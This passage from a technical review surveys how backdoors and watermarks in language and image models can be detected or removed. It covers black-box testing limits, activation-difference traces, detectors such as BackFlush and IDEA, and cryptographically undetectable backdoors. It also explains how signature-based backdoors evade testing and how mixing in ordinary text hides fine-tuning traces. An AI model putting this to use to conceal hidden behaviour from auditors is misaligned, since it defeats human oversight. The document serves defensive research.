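Asking for more replies doesn't help if none of the prompts contains the trigger. Gao and colleagues use at most 25 prompts per test, and even a million ordinary prompts would probably not include a rare trigger, given the earlier bound on trigger probability. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor may also change replies to ordinary prompts enough for a sensitive test to detect, but fine-tuning without a backdoor may do the same. If a provider says that it has fine-tuned a model, a positive result therefore adds almost no information.

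Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates what this means for estimates of risk. Suppose a model always fails when the trigger is present and never otherwise. The trigger appears in one test prompt in a million but in half the prompts in actual use. After m random tests, the average error of any estimate of the failure rate in use is, in the worst case, at least

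(0.5/4) · (1 − 0.000001)^m

With 100,000 tests, this is about 11 percentage points.

A tester can also choose each prompt based on earlier replies, but Srivastava proves that this doesn't always help. If the triggers are a random-looking share e of all inputs, and other inputs reveal nothing about them, m queries find a trigger with probability at most m · e. Triggers planted by fine-tuning are often less well hidden. In several of the image backdoors described earlier, part of a trigger was sometimes enough to activate the behaviour, so a tester who finds part of a trigger can search for the rest.

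*SilentCall* (2026) studies date-activated backdoors in language models that use tools. It recommends varying the context, tools and temperature, and testing harder wherever behaviour starts to shift. How to build such a test is still an open question.

### Finding a watermark without the key

An always-on watermark affects ordinary outputs, so a tester may be able to recognise its pattern without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for three families of text watermark. A tester can run these tests without the original model.

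One test checks for watermarks that favour a different set of tokens after each context. Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list, and they vary the opening words and a digit repeated just before the choice. If the model has such a watermark, changing the digit can change which fruit it favours, and the effect is the same across different openings. The main experiments used ten openings, nine digits and 100 replies for each combination, at an estimated cost of under $3.

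Another test repeats the same prompt many times and counts the different replies. It exposes the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which preserves the distribution on average over keys. Once the owner fixes the key, each starting place in the key's list of random numbers gives only one reply to a given prompt. With 256 starting places, 1,000 requests should produce about 251 different replies, and with 2,048 starting places, about 791. An unmarked model given an open-ended prompt should almost never produce the same 50-token reply twice.

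The remaining test covers watermarks that switch off when a context repeats. The tester makes the model repeat a context, which reveals the unmarked probabilities, and compares them with the model's answers in a fresh context.

Across seven open models, each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 only for the family of watermarks it was designed to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues found no evidence of these watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the tests can't rule out watermarks of other designs. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) describes a method that also detects several kinds of watermark, by comparing replies to similar prompts.

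The fruit test would miss a watermark that favours the same tokens everywhere, because it relies on the favoured tokens changing with the context. This matters for watermarks in the weights, since a fixed set of tokens is the easiest token-set rule for a model to learn. The bias-based watermark of Christ and colleagues also favours the same tokens everywhere. Someone with the original model could find the bias by comparing token frequencies, but to anyone else it looks like an ordinary preference for certain words.

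Cryptographic watermarks set a more general limit on tests run without the key. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a theoretical scheme and a practical one, of which only the first has a formal guarantee of undetectability.

*Finding needles in a haystack* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to give low scores to a clean collection of images and high scores to a suspect one. Ordinary images occur in both collections and pull the scores in opposite directions, so the network learns mainly from the marked images. When about 5% of the suspect images were marked, the AUC was above 0.9 for most single watermarks and above 0.7 for mixtures. The method needs clean images that closely resemble the suspect ones. *AWPD* (2026) reports that existing detectors can barely recognise watermarking algorithms they haven't encountered.

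A tester with the original image model could generate clean images from the same prompts used for the suspect model, then train a network to tell the two sets apart. But the network might respond to any difference between them, such as a slight shift in colour. If it could reliably classify images it hadn't seen in training, that would show that the distributions differ, but not that the difference is a watermark.

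### Traces inside the model

A tester who has both sets of weights can also compare activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 language models that had undergone narrow fine-tuning, for example on false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens:

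δ_j = E[h_θ,j − h_0,j]

Here h_θ,j and h_0,j are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at token j.

To interpret this difference, they inserted it into a simple prompt and looked at which tokens the model then predicted. For a model trained on the baking facts, "Culinary" was among the top tokens, although the texts had nothing to do with baking. They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations during text generation, which made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

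Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to another language model and let it send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They attribute the traces to overfitting. If all the training texts are about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

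#### Mixing in ordinary data

Adding ordinary web text to the training data made the traces much harder to read. With 40,000 fine-tuning texts, adding 4,000 ordinary ones substantially reduced the traces. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the investigating model's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. Some relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen3 1.7B with 80,000 ordinary texts. The ordinary text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

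Mixing in web text resembles sample replay, except that the text comes from people instead of the original model. A model fine-tuned with a preservation term may therefore also have fainter traces, so finding none would be weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues didn't test backdoors with secret triggers. If a backdoor changes activations only when its trigger is present, averages over ordinary text could miss it.

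Two models can have similar outputs but different activations. For example, the rescaling of neighbouring layers mentioned under weight penalties changes the activations between those layers but leaves every output unchanged. A low matching loss is therefore weak evidence that two models work the same way inside, and a large activation difference doesn't prove that a model has a hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues don't report the KL divergence between their models' outputs, so their experiments don't show how strong the traces can be at a given level of drift.

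### Detectors for backdoors

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a detector that doesn't search for the trigger. They argue that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The tester makes up new triggers and responses, then measures how badly the suspect model and a clean model predict those responses. The detector reports a backdoor if

L_clean − L_suspect > τ

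where each L is the loss before the models have had much training on the new examples, and τ is a threshold.

In the published test, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with nine backdoors started with a clearly lower loss than a clean version, and the gap was similar with fewer backdoors. This is promising, but Rachapudi and colleagues do not report false positive or detection rates. They also trained the backdoored model on one part of the probe data and tested it on another, so the lower loss may only reflect familiarity with that kind of example. A model fine-tuned on similar examples without a backdoor would be a useful control. The detector also needs a trustworthy clean model, and even a correct alarm might come from an owner's fingerprint.

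Rachapudi and colleagues describe three other detectors. ConfGuard looks for unusually confident predictions, POTS needs checkpoints from training, and SANDE needs a guess at the malicious response. *SilentCall*'s audit compares the suspect model with a harmless one trained with the same recipe. This is a better control than the original model because it separates the effects of a backdoor from those of ordinary fine-tuning. But a publisher may misdescribe the recipe, and the paper doesn't test how closely the two recipes have to match. The evidence comes from two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one harmful action.

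A monitor can instead detect a backdoor when it activates. *IDEA* (2026) presents an alarm for agents that operate apps by looking at the screen and clicking. It checks whether one region of the screen dominates the agent's decision or whether the user's instruction no longer controls it. In tests with altered screens, the alarm's scores separated triggered steps from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.990. Its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the clean steps used to set the threshold are statistically like those in use. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the model is clean, since the trigger may not have appeared yet.

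These detectors are for language models and agents, and Rachapudi and colleagues leave image generators to future work. For diffusion models, a tester with the original weights could compare noise predictions directly, but could miss a rare prompt trigger just as easily.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Undetectable means that every efficient test T satisfies

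|P(T reports a backdoor | backdoored model) − P(T reports a backdoor | honest model)| ≤ negl(n)

where n is the length of the secret key and negl(n) eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. In the black-box version, T can choose inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, T also receives the model's weights and architecture and the training data.

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer if one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which no efficient program can do if the cryptographic assumption holds. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

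The white-box result is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to certain methods that start with random features and train a model on top of them. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and data but tampers with the randomness, in such a way that no efficient test can distinguish the features from properly random ones. Both results concern supervised models, such as classifiers, not modern image or text generators.

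*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) discusses an extension to language models in which Draguns and others write the trigger-checking rule directly into the weights. Srivastava gives a related result for black-box tests, in which someone with secret information can create triggers once the model is in use. Neither result gives the white-box guarantee for an ordinary fine-tuned language model.

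#### Why a preservation term gives no such guarantee

A preservation term lowers average drift on the training prompts, but a change is undetectable only if every efficient test fails, including tests that use other prompts or combine many replies. Combining replies can reveal a shift too small to find in one, as in the pooled test for French answers. The tests of Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a few replies to well-chosen prompts are often enough to reveal a change.

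Detecting fine-tuning is easier than detecting a backdoor. Undetectability is defined by comparing a backdoored model with an honest one, and an honest provider may also have fine-tuned its model. The lack of a proof that a backdoor is undetectable also doesn't give testers a way to detect it.

Kaneko proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples can't have one kind of cryptographic protection. Here a label says whether an input is a trigger, and so which response the model should learn. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples and B a program that checks whether the backdoor has activated. Then

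h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a trigger recogniser. Anyone with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get one too. So if the trigger rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, this kind of training can't plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recognise triggers rose together. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

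This theorem seems to cover two-part training when the trigger affects only which response the model learns for each prompt. It does not cover direct edits to the weights or training inputs optimised against a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which someone checking an unfamiliar model lacks. The result is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators may have collected some examples.

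### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Kaneko treats removal as a separate problem from detection, and in some cases it is easier. Suppose the correct answer for a string of bits x is whether a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Then

f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

where ⊕ gives 1 in each position where two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. A user can draw r at random, ask the model about x ⊕ r and r, and combine the two answers. Each question on its own is a completely random string. If the model is wrong on one string in a million, the combined answer is therefore wrong at most twice in a million times, even if x is the trigger. The user never has to know whether the model has a backdoor.

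This works because a known rule connects the correct answers for different inputs. No such rule connects the right reply to one prompt with the right replies to random other prompts, so the method doesn't work for text or images in general.

BackFlush's removal method is more practical but has no proof. Rachapudi and colleagues fine-tune the suspect model on ordinary questions and a set of science questions. They then train it to reverse the direction of its internal representation of the science questions, while continuing to train it on the ordinary ones. In their experiments, this removed backdoors even when the method wasn't given their triggers. They measure perplexity on simple stories.

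| Model family | Triggers that worked, before → after (%) | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.60 → 0.98 | 5.73 → 6.39 |
| Llama | 93.27 → 0.83 | 5.83 → 7.28 |
| Qwen | 98.53 → 0.73 | 5.50 → 6.13 |

The seven earlier defences in the same comparison left between 13% and 60% of triggers working. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, so it's unclear how large a model the method has worked on. Perplexity rose by 11% to 25%, which suggests that removal itself caused noticeable drift.

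The owner's watermark also survived in all three models. When Rachapudi and colleagues replaced the reversal step with a standard unlearning method, both the backdoors and the watermark disappeared. They attribute the watermark's survival to their own method's gentler updates. That doesn't fully explain the result, because they describe the watermark as a trigger with a planted response, just like a backdoor, and nothing in the method specifies which one to keep. Until the cause is known, an owner can't assume that every watermark would survive or that every backdoor would disappear.
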